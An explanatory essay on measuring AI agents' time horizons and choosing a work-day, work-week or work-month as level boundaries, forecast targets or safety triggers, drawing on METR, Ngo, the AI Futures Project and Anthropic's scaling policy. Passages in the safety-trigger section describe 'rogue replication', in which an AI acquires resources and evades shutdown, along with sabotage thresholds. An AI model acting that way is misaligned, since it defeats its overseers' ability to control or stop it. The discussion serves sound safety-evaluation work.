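# Choosing a work-day, a work-week or a work-month as a level boundary for AI agents

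## What the durations measure and how hours become days, weeks and months

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out a task in many steps. Researchers can express an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the working time a skilled person needs for the tasks the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

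The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its researchers introduced the method in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and credit the underlying idea to Richard Ngo. In 2023, Ngo proposed the term t-AGI for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task.

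Because the scale is in hours, people who want to sort agents into levels tend to use familiar amounts of working time: 8 hours for a work-day, 40 for a work-week, about 167 for a work-month and about 2,000 for a work-year. A duration becomes a threshold when someone uses it as a boundary between levels or as the trigger for some action. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, puts recent models at about a work-week.

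### From human times to a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a fixed set of tasks, the task suite. It calls these people baseliners and times their work. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take them seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. At the long end, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor takes eight hours.

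A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one baseliner takes 4 hours and another takes 16, the geometric mean is 8 hours (the square root of 4 × 16), while the ordinary average is 10. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explained in episode 47 of the AXRP podcast that some people take much longer than others and that the team did not want those cases to dominate. Where METR has no usable baseline, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

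Baseliners have skill but little context, meaning knowledge of a particular project, codebase or organisation. When Kwa and colleagues took real problems from METR's code repository, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At those ratios, eight hours of work for a newcomer would take an insider about half an hour to just over an hour and a half. METR designs the tasks in its suite to need little context, which should narrow the gap, but a "work-day" on this scale is still closer to the day of a new hire or freelancer than to that of an established employee.

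The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits this formula to the results:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the agent has an even chance of success. The slope β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

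With β equal to 1 and natural logarithms, the formula reduces to h/(h + t). An agent with a time horizon of 8 hours therefore has an 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, chance of completing a two-hour task. The table also includes a second agent with the same time horizon and a flatter slope.

| Human time of the task | Chance of success, β = 1 | Chance of success, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 70% |
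| 8 hours (work-day) | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (work-week) | 17% | 28% |
| 167 hours (work-month) | 5% | 14% |

Both agents are exactly at a work-day threshold, but the second fails more often on short tasks and succeeds more often on long ones. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) rearranges the formula to give the time horizon at any success rate p as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 80%, the first agent has a time horizon of 2 hours and the second one of about 48 minutes. Both slopes are plausible. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. The March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, imply a β near 0.6.

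Nguyen and Fithian give a more general definition, which does not depend on this particular curve. They average the agent's chance of success over all tasks of human time t in some population, and assume that this average falls steadily as t grows. The time horizon at success rate q is the duration at which the average equals q. Because the definition includes the population of tasks, an agent's time horizon is always for a particular kind of task, such as software tasks. In a January note by one of the paper's main authors, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

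The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a good deal. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent draws from the fitted curve. Running an agent again on a task it has failed is therefore less useful than a 50% success rate might suggest.

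### What a time horizon does not measure

An eight-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and METR's calculation does not include the agent's running time. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Readers therefore cannot infer a time horizon from an announcement that an agent ran for thirty hours, because a person might have needed three hours or three hundred for the same result.

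The January note describes the quantity as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, small jobs cannot be added together. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

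The time horizon also does not measure how much freedom an agent has, which depends on what its operators permit. Operators may require an agent with a work-week time horizon to ask for approval before every command, yet let a simple backup script run unattended for years. In METR's tests, the degree of freedom hardly varies. Whether a task takes a person nine minutes or eight hours, the agent gets instructions and tools and works alone until it submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. A level system meant to govern permissions needs a separate scale for them.

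### Working hours and calendar hours

All durations on this scale are measured in working hours. Kwa and colleagues put one month at "approximately 167 working hours" because humans cannot work around the clock. They do not explain how they derived the figure, but it matches a 2,000-hour working year divided by 12. Elsewhere in the paper, they divide an annual salary by 2,000 hours to price an engineer's time. Other conventions give slightly different monthly totals.

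| Basis | Calculation | Hours in a month |
|---|---|---|
| French statutory 35-hour week | 35 × 52 ÷ 12 | 152 |
| Four 40-hour weeks | 4 × 40 | 160 |
| 40-hour week, 50 weeks a year | 2,000 ÷ 12 | 167 |
| 40-hour week, 52 weeks a year | 2,080 ÷ 12 | 173 |
| Calendar month of 30 days | 30 × 24 | 720 |

The choice among 160, 167 and 173 hours hardly matters. The largest exceeds the smallest by 8%, while the error bars on a measured time horizon have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to the January note. A written threshold should still state the number of hours, because confusing working time with calendar time causes a far larger error. A calendar month is 4.3 times as long as a work-month. A calendar week contains 168 hours, so an agent that runs non-stop for seven days has run for about a work-month's hours, but that running time is not evidence that it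 can complete work-month tasks.

### Where the eight-hour day and the forty-hour week come from

The standard work-day and work-week began as limits on working hours, not as measures of tasks. Robert Owen, a Welsh mill-owner and social reformer, popularised the division of the day into eight hours of labour, eight of recreation and eight of rest in the 1810s, when factory shifts were commonly much longer. Stonemasons in Melbourne won an eight-hour day in 1856, and American unions demanded it in a nationwide strike in May 1886. In 1919, the International Labour Organization's first convention limited industrial work to 8 hours a day and 48 hours a week, so the international standard week was six days long.

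The forty-hour week came later. Henry Ford gave his factory workers a five-day week in 1926, and during the Depression campaigners pressed for shorter weeks, partly to spread the available jobs among more people. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 allowed weeks longer than 44 hours but required extra pay for the additional hours. It lowered that threshold in stages to 40 by 1940.

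These campaigns and laws set how long an employer could keep a worker at the ordinary wage. The people behind them were concerned with rest, health, pay and unemployment, and had no reason to ask whether a task that takes eight or forty hours differs in kind from a shorter one. It may, but the history of these units is not evidence that it does.

The convention of an eight-hour work-day also affects some of the measurements. METR's original suite included seven machine-learning research tasks with a human time of exactly eight hours, because baseliners were told to score as high as they could within that limit. METR then set the pass mark at the average score of those who had spent between seven and nine hours. An agent that succeeds on one of these tasks has matched what an expert achieves in a work-day, though the expert could have improved the result with more time.

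### How far apart the thresholds lie

Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so the natural way to compare two thresholds is to count the doublings between them. This number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longer duration to the shorter. Kwa and colleagues, for instance, count roughly eight doublings from the 39-minute time horizon of OpenAI's o1 model to one month. Doubling 39 minutes eight times gives 166 hours, which confirms that they mean a work-month. Reaching a calendar month would take about two more doublings.

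The last two columns of the next table show how long the doublings would take at two rates. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and the recent doubling time in Faisal's report is 3.6 months.

| Step | Factor | Doublings | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-day to work-week (8 to 40 hours) | 5 | 2.3 | 16 months | 8 months |
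| Work-week to work-month (40 to 167 hours) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 14 months | 7 months |
| Work-month to work-year (167 to 2,000 hours) | 12 | 3.6 | 25 months | 13 months |

The familiar units are unevenly spaced. On a logarithmic scale, the steps from work-day to work-week and from work-week to work-month are similar in size, but the step from work-month to work-year is more than half as large again as either. Someone who numbers the four units as levels 1 to 4 and expects agents to take about the same time to move from each level to the next will be wrong about the last step by many months, even if the trend holds perfectly. Multiplying by a constant gives equal steps. Multiplying by five gives 8, 40, 200 and 1,000 hours, and multiplying by four gives 8, 32, 128, 512 and 2,048, but most of these durations have no everyday name.

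Equal numbers of doublings may still not add equal difficulty. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The straight line fitted well outside that range, but the longest tasks in their data take 30 hours, less than a work-week, and they see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will follow the same line. The 2.1 doublings between a work-week and a work-month could add less difficulty than the 2.3 between a work-day and a work-week, or much more.

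## Deciding what a duration threshold is for

Nobody knows how much harder month-long tasks are than week-long ones, and how much that matters depends on what a boundary is for. People use durations on this scale to mark levels of ability, to set the target of a forecast, or to decide when an AI company should strengthen its safeguards. One duration seldom suits all three uses. A level should be easy to recognise and a sensible distance from its neighbours. A forecast target should lie where the predicted event is most likely to happen. A trigger for safeguards has to come early enough for people to act, and someone must be able to measure it at the time.

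### Rungs on a scale of ability

The t-AGI ladder comes from Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). Ngo thought that as AI improved, it made less sense to treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a binary threshold, and proposed a continuous scale instead. The scale compares what an AI can do with no time limit to what human experts can do within a time limit of t.

The last column of the table counts the doublings of working time from the rung below.

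| Rung | Some of Ngo's example tasks | Doublings from the rung below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images | – |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts, justifying an opinion | 5.9 |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, most tasks in white-collar jobs | 5.9 |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers | 3.0 |
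| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making novel scientific discoveries | 4.4 |
| 1 year | Basically everything | 3.6 |

Ngo's scale has no level for a week. It stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always divide longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, into parts that do not require knowledge of the whole. One reader objected that learning a profession such as surgery takes longer than a year and does not divide that way. To describe abilities beyond those of any individual, Ngo adds a number of people, n, to the duration, t. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t, and Ngo pictures superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI.

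Ngo expected long tasks to be harder for AIs, partly because training on them takes more computing power, and he cited Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines for this point. In that report, the computing power needed for training depends partly on horizon length, which is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. Training takes far more computing power if this requires a month of activity rather than a second. Kwa and colleagues name Cotra's report and one by Joseph Carlsmith, also from 2020, as earlier discussions of concepts similar to their own. However, Cotra's horizon length describes how a model learns, while METR's measure describes what a finished agent can do. One reader of Ngo's post expected that a model trained mostly on short tasks would need only a little extra training to manage long ones. If so, a model could complete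 long tasks even though the horizon length for most of its training was short.

A measured time horizon also covers a much narrower range of tasks than one of Ngo's levels. To be a one-day AGI, a system must beat most experts on most cognitive tasks, including essays and business negotiations. An eight-hour time horizon reflects only the tasks in one suite. METR's original suite had 170 automatically scored tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and none involving business deals. An agent can therefore have an eight-hour time horizon on METR's suite and still be well short of Ngo's one-day level.

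How far short depends on how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which Ngo and a reader debated under the post. The reader compared two jobs that might each take a person a month. One was summarising a 10,000-page book, which AI might soon manage. The other was working out the design of a new type of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), which the reader thought language models would never manage without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but predicted that it would become able to do them closer together in time than people would otherwise expect.

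Evidence from 2026 suggests that a single model could be at several levels at once if the boundaries were a day, a week, a month and a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of 1 March, public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks whose results are easy to check. Even a month is about 14 times METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about that time. Some of the gap may come from the generous budget in the Redwood estimate, which allows the AI to spend about as much as a human would cost for the same work. METR's much shorter time horizons for visual computer use widen the range at the lower end.

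Levels for describing agents should therefore each include a kind of work, as in "work-week, software". The choice of durations is otherwise fairly free. A badly placed boundary makes an agent's label unhelpful but does not by itself endanger anyone, so it is enough for the durations to use memorable units and be tolerably spaced.

### Targets for a forecast

Forecasters have used durations in two ways. One is to choose a duration and estimate when AI will reach it, as Kwa and colleagues did. By extending their trend, they estimated that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of a work-month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best models were at about a work-week in November 2026 and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the models will reach a work-month around mid-2027, a year before the start of that range. Both estimates are for tasks like those in METR's suite, and Kwa and colleagues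 warn that trends could be slower on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts with an event and estimates the time horizon that goes with it. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the event is the arrival of a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, the company that owns this system could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates the 80% time horizon such a system would need on a version of METR's suite extended to longer tasks. Eli Lifland's median was 10 years and Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.

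The success rate is one of several reasons these durations are long. A month at 80% success is a much higher bar than Kwa and colleagues' month at 50%.

The required duration also depends on whether the threshold refers to test tasks or real work. Lifland and Jurkovic put the requirement at six months for real tasks, timed on the best people with strong incentives. Lifland's figure for METR-style tasks is 20 times that, to make up for difficulties that the suite leaves out. In a second forecasting method, Lifland and Jurkovic accounted for those difficulties separately, so they could start from a much shorter duration, a work-month at 80%, on projects with clear instructions, ready-made tests and at most 20,000 lines of code. They then added time for AI to learn to handle codebases of over 500,000 lines, to work from a vague description without tests, to run several connected projects, to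 specialise, and to become fast and cheap enough. Lifland's median estimates for these and other remaining gaps add up to about two years of progress at the 2024 pace.

Replacing a whole staff is also harder than completing a typical task. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a somewhat easier target, the "automated coder", which can replace all the coders at a leading AI company. It must still be able to do the longest and most awkward jobs, including those that many people share. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered in the same publication whether an 80% time horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

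The group's estimates have since changed but have not converged. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the requirement from 3 years to 1 year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. Lifland's estimate was 125 years, or about 250,000 working hours. That is more than anyone could work in a lifetime, so the figure only makes sense as a point on an extended curve. In a reply to readers on the project's blog, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder can be less reliable and that the tasks it must do are shorter, partly because the two forecasters count time differently when many people work in parallel.

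A 125-fold disagreement has less effect on the forecast than one might expect. Lifland calculated that raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 years, with Kokotajlo's other settings nearly unchanged, moves the forecast for the automated coder from October 2028 to December 2029. That increase is seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. They take only 14 months in the model because its doublings speed up as tasks get longer.

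This speed-up is itself a guess, and the forecast depends heavily on it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model on this point. According to the note, changing the one parameter that controls whether doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If doublings do speed up, a forecaster can be wrong about the required duration by a factor of a hundred and still get the date roughly right, but if they don't, the same mistake puts the date off by years.

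Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project reduced the time horizon to one of three forecasting methods. It wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite one does. The forecasters now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. They find it easier to estimate the uplift an automated coder implies than the time horizon, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure. In a simple version of the calculation, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and places the automated coder at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three methods, including one that extrapolates revenue, gave similar dates.

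A forecast aims to predict when an event will happen, and the duration threshold is a rough translation of that event into task length. The threshold should be a best estimate, because predicting the event a year too early is as wrong as predicting it a year too late. It can be far longer than any task in a test suite, since a forecaster only has to extend a curve to it.

### Triggers for safeguards

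A trigger commits someone to act. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a duration as a trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, an AI's ability to sustain and copy itself without human help. Reaching it would have required stronger safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities. It tested for them by seeing whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

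Reaching the checkpoint led to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but did not require the safeguards themselves. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company set the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that abilities at that level did not call for the stronger protections, so it tied that level to a less demanding response.

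The checkpoint was also imprecise. Two hours and eight hours are two doublings apart, or 14 months of progress at the long-run rate. The checkpoint also referred to "a wide range" of tasks without specifying a success rate. Two careful evaluators could have disagreed by more than a year about when a model reached it.

METR's reports on individual models give a more exact number, with a different meaning. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model released in late 2025, METR considered two dangers. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires resources, operates independently of people and evades shutdown. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 42 minutes. METR projected how far OpenAI's models could advance in six months, using fast but plausible growth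 rates and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI was already using similar models internally. This gave an upper estimate of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and judged that level too low for catastrophic risk from either danger.

The argument for 20 hours rests partly on how often agents fail and how much human review their work needs. METR expected agents at that level to still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. It also expected them to do worse in real settings than in tests, since earlier agents that solved hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. Agents that fail this often need human review, but a tenfold speed-up leaves almost no time for it, because checking AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to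 write it, at least in some areas. The report is somewhat limited as independent evidence because METR relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, which also had to approve the text before publication.

METR therefore considered agents with a time horizon below twenty hours very unlikely to be dangerous. It did not claim that an agent with a time horizon of 25 hours would be dangerous. METR's measurements now put the best models at about a work-week, so a developer can no longer argue that they fall below the threshold and needs other evidence, such as how the agents behave or how closely people monitor them.

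### Measuring the rate of progress instead

The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy contains no duration trigger for automated research. Under version 3.4, in force since July, there are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several parts:

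- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automated research or engineering, and not from more staff or computing power.
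- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Double" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would give a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

The policy also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much easier. Progress comes partly from computing power, which AI's help with research does not directly speed up, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra adds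 that ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and guesses that sustaining the doubled rate now requires speeding up labour about tenfold. These rough figures imply that AI can transform researchers' daily work well before the company crosses the threshold.

A rate-of-progress trigger has a clear advantage over a duration trigger because it responds to the runaway acceleration people fear, whatever kind of ability produces it. Thousands of agents that complete one-hour tasks cheaply might speed up research a great deal without lengthening any agent's measured time horizon, because METR counts only serial work. A duration trigger would miss this speedup. It could also give a false alarm when agents pass long tests but are of little practical use. METR's early-2025 study of experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity benefit from AI, even though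 models at the time already had 50% time horizons of about an hour.

The first weakness of the rate trigger is that an observed doubling becomes visible only after months of faster progress, by which time AI may be doing much of the research. The words "or expects" allow the company to act sooner. Anthropic told investors in early November 2026 that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Cotra had already concluded from METR's assessment that the company had met it, so informed readers of the same definition can evidently disagree about the date.

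Outsiders also have trouble checking such a trigger. They can measure a model's time horizon if they have access to the model, but they need a company's internal records to measure its rate of progress. Much of METR's evidence about acceleration at Anthropic is missing from the public version for this reason. The baseline, which is the progress that would have occurred without AI's help, can only be estimated. Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026 after readers questioned the original language about compressing two years of progress into one. It revised the threshold again in July and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

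Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue without the runaway acceleration the threshold is meant to detect. This leaves a gap, because the company could still be relying on AI for most of its research. The threshold can also miss rogue replication, since an agent might be able to survive on its own without speeding up research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage, which depends partly on how much people rely on them and what they can access, and neither task length nor the rate of progress measures those factors.

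### Why a trigger should be lower than a forecast target

Suppose a company expects serious danger to begin at some time horizon but does not know which. If it sets the trigger too low, it spends money on safeguards early and perhaps delays a product. If it sets the trigger too high, the danger arrives first. When the second mistake is more costly, the trigger should be below the company's best estimate, and a standard result in decision theory gives the distance. Assume that each cost grows with the number of doublings by which the trigger misses. The expected cost is then lowest when

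probability that danger begins below the trigger = E/(E + L)

where E is the cost per doubling of being early and L is the cost per doubling of being late. If the two are equal, the answer is one half, and the trigger belongs at the median, just like a forecast target. If being late is nine times as costly, the answer is 1/10.

Lifland and Jurkovic give ranges as well as medians, so their estimates show how large the difference can be. The estimates are for a superhuman coder, which stands in here for whatever event a company wants to prepare for. There is a one-in-ten chance that the true requirement is below the lower end of an 80% range.

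| Estimate of the required 80% time horizon | Median (forecast target) | Lower end of the range (trigger if lateness costs nine times as much) |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, METR's suite | 1.5 months | 16 hours |
| Both authors, real work tasks | 6 months | 1 week |
| Lifland, METR's suite, extended | 10 years | 1 month |

With the same beliefs, a forecaster would use six months for real work and a cautious company would use a work-week. The forecaster's threshold is about 25 times longer, but neither is mistaken. The success rate still matters when reading the table. The time horizon at 50% success is usually four to six times the horizon at 80%, so a work-week at 80% corresponds to roughly 160 to 240 hours at 50%, which is a work-month or somewhat more on METR's headline measure.

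Safeguards also take time to build. If they take six months, the trigger must be set six months of progress below the dangerous level. That means dividing the dangerous level by 3.2 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or by 1.8 if it is seven months. A company that wants protections in place when its models reach a work-month should start building them at about 53 hours in the first case and 92 in the second. Measurement error, gaps between evaluations, and any period in which the company uses a model internally before testing it lower the figure further.

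A trigger must also lie within the range that someone can measure. Kokotajlo can forecast with a one-year requirement although no suite contains year-long tasks, but a company that adopted one year as its trigger would have no way to test whether it was time to act. Even a work-week was longer than any task in METR's original suite.

The argument for a low trigger weakens as the response becomes more expensive. Pausing development or securing a model against the best-resourced states costs far more than running extra tests, and a company that does such things too early may abandon its trigger, much as Anthropic downgraded its first autonomy threshold. A company could use a sequence of triggers instead of choosing a single level. A work-day could prompt closer evaluation, a work-week could prompt the company to start preparing safeguards, and stronger evidence of danger could prompt it to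 apply them. Anthropic notes in its policy that it may be sensible to supplement its rate-of-progress threshold with earlier or more easily measured ones, which would require less demanding versions of the same protections.

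## Weighing the reasons for a work-day, a work-week and a work-month

METR gives two explicit reasons for choosing a work-month, describes what tasks of about a work-day are like, and offers very little support for a work-week. The most interesting argument, about how long new employees take to become useful, supports the work-month but relies on an assumption that METR's tasks do not test.

### Work-day: a complete small project

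Kwa and colleagues illustrate their scale with five tasks and describe what work of roughly each length is like.

| Human time | Example task | Work of about this length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | Tests knowledge that software engineers need |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | – |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | Can be the easiest meaningful step of a real project, such as configuring a common software package |
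| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | The shortest tasks that could be stand-alone projects with economic value |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster with custom code for a graphics processor | Valuable software projects |

The best reason for placing a boundary at a work-day is that an agent that can complete day-long tasks can deliver a small project that a customer might otherwise buy from a freelancer. If an agent can only complete ten-minute tasks, a person has to choose the steps and assemble the results.

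The same descriptions support a boundary at one hour at least as well as one at a work-day. Stand-alone projects begin at about an hour, three doublings before an eight-hour work-day. Projects become larger and more valuable between one hour and eight, but Kwa and colleagues describe nothing new that appears at eight.

Eight hours was also close to the longest attempt that METR could time. It paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and David Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that the hardest tasks took people about six to ten hours. A few tasks in the suite were longer, but METR acknowledged in its January note that most of the longer tasks have no baselines. These practical limits help explain why eight hours is so prominent in METR's work, but they are no reason to expect agents to change at that length.

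The professionals METR hired did not reliably complete day-long tasks either. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for them in the same way as for AI agents. They expected about eight hours, since the professionals could spend that long on a task, but the result was about 1.5 hours. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or abandon a hard task for one with better expected earnings. Still, an agent that fails half of all eight-hour tasks is not necessarily less dependable than a professional facing the same tasks for the first time.

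Day-long tasks also differ in what makes them long. Rein gave AXRP two examples. In one, an engineer must restore a partly scrambled neural network by analysing data and running experiments. In the other, the engineer must break a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint, by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. Rein said the second task relies more on expertise than on a long series of actions. METR would like its measure to exclude expertise and reflect something closer to the number of actions, but an agent could do well on the MD5 task mainly because it has read about the right attack.

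An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that an agent can take over a job with eight-hour days. METR gives three reasons on its web page:

- The human times come from people with little context, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon cannot necessarily do what an established employee does in eight hours.
- The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time horizons vary greatly between fields.
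- Most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score, while METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring.

As an extreme example of the second point, the January note reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

On the third point, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these properties, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional property lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, going from 3.2 properties to 9 would lower an agent's success rate by 47 points, for example from 50% to about 3%.

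That calculation extends a straight line beyond the data. It probably also exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose properties they expected to give models trouble. The direction of the effect is still clear, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Reliability is another obstacle. According to the January note, some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds more than 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. Doubling the time horizon also does not double the work an agent can take over. The agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and take people longer to fix. A work-day is therefore a reasonable label for an agent that can often complete a small, self-contained software project,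 but misleading for one meant to replace an employee.

### Work-week: a familiar unit with little else behind it

METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) used the week as a milestone. METR wrote that agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend lasted another two to four years. It did not explain why a week would matter more than three days or two weeks.

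In an appendix to the paper, Kwa and colleagues thought it likely that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research and development once time horizons reached "tens of hours". They expected this automation to shorten the time it would then take for horizons to reach a work-month.

The claim is a weak argument for 40 hours because it supports 25 or 70 hours equally well. "Tens of hours" could mean anything from 20 to 90, a range of more than two doublings, and the appendix contains no calculation connecting task length to the amount of research that AI could automate.

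A critic questions the connection itself in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025). Software engineering includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the critic doubts that progress on simple tasks like the first shows how far AI is from doing the second. Readers of the essay replied that the time-horizon trend, like other regularities in machine learning, can be useful for prediction without a theory behind it. That reply supports using the trend to predict when agents will reach 40 hours, but not what they will be able to do for AI research when they get there.

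Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, comes closest to arguing for weeks. He asks readers to imagine that every human AI researcher suddenly had a team of ten digital engineers, each able to complete multi-week projects on its own. This could more than double the field's productivity, and the faster research could produce better AI and start a feedback loop.

Length matters here because handing over a whole project is easier than supervising many small steps. But "multi-week" means at least 80 hours. The argument also depends as much on the number of engineers and their autonomy as on the length of their projects. At a 50% success rate, ten engineers would complete about half of their projects, and a researcher would have to find out which ones. If checking takes long enough, the gain could be much smaller than Todd suggests.

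METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also describes some tasks that take people more than 20 hours, including recreating a Flash video game by interacting with it, writing an efficient solver for a complicated form of tic-tac-toe, making a program that shows when and where to stargaze, and building a text-based adventure game from a written specification. METR tested the model and an early version of it on the stargazing and adventure-game tasks. They failed all five attempts at each task, though one attempt at the stargazing program partly succeeded.

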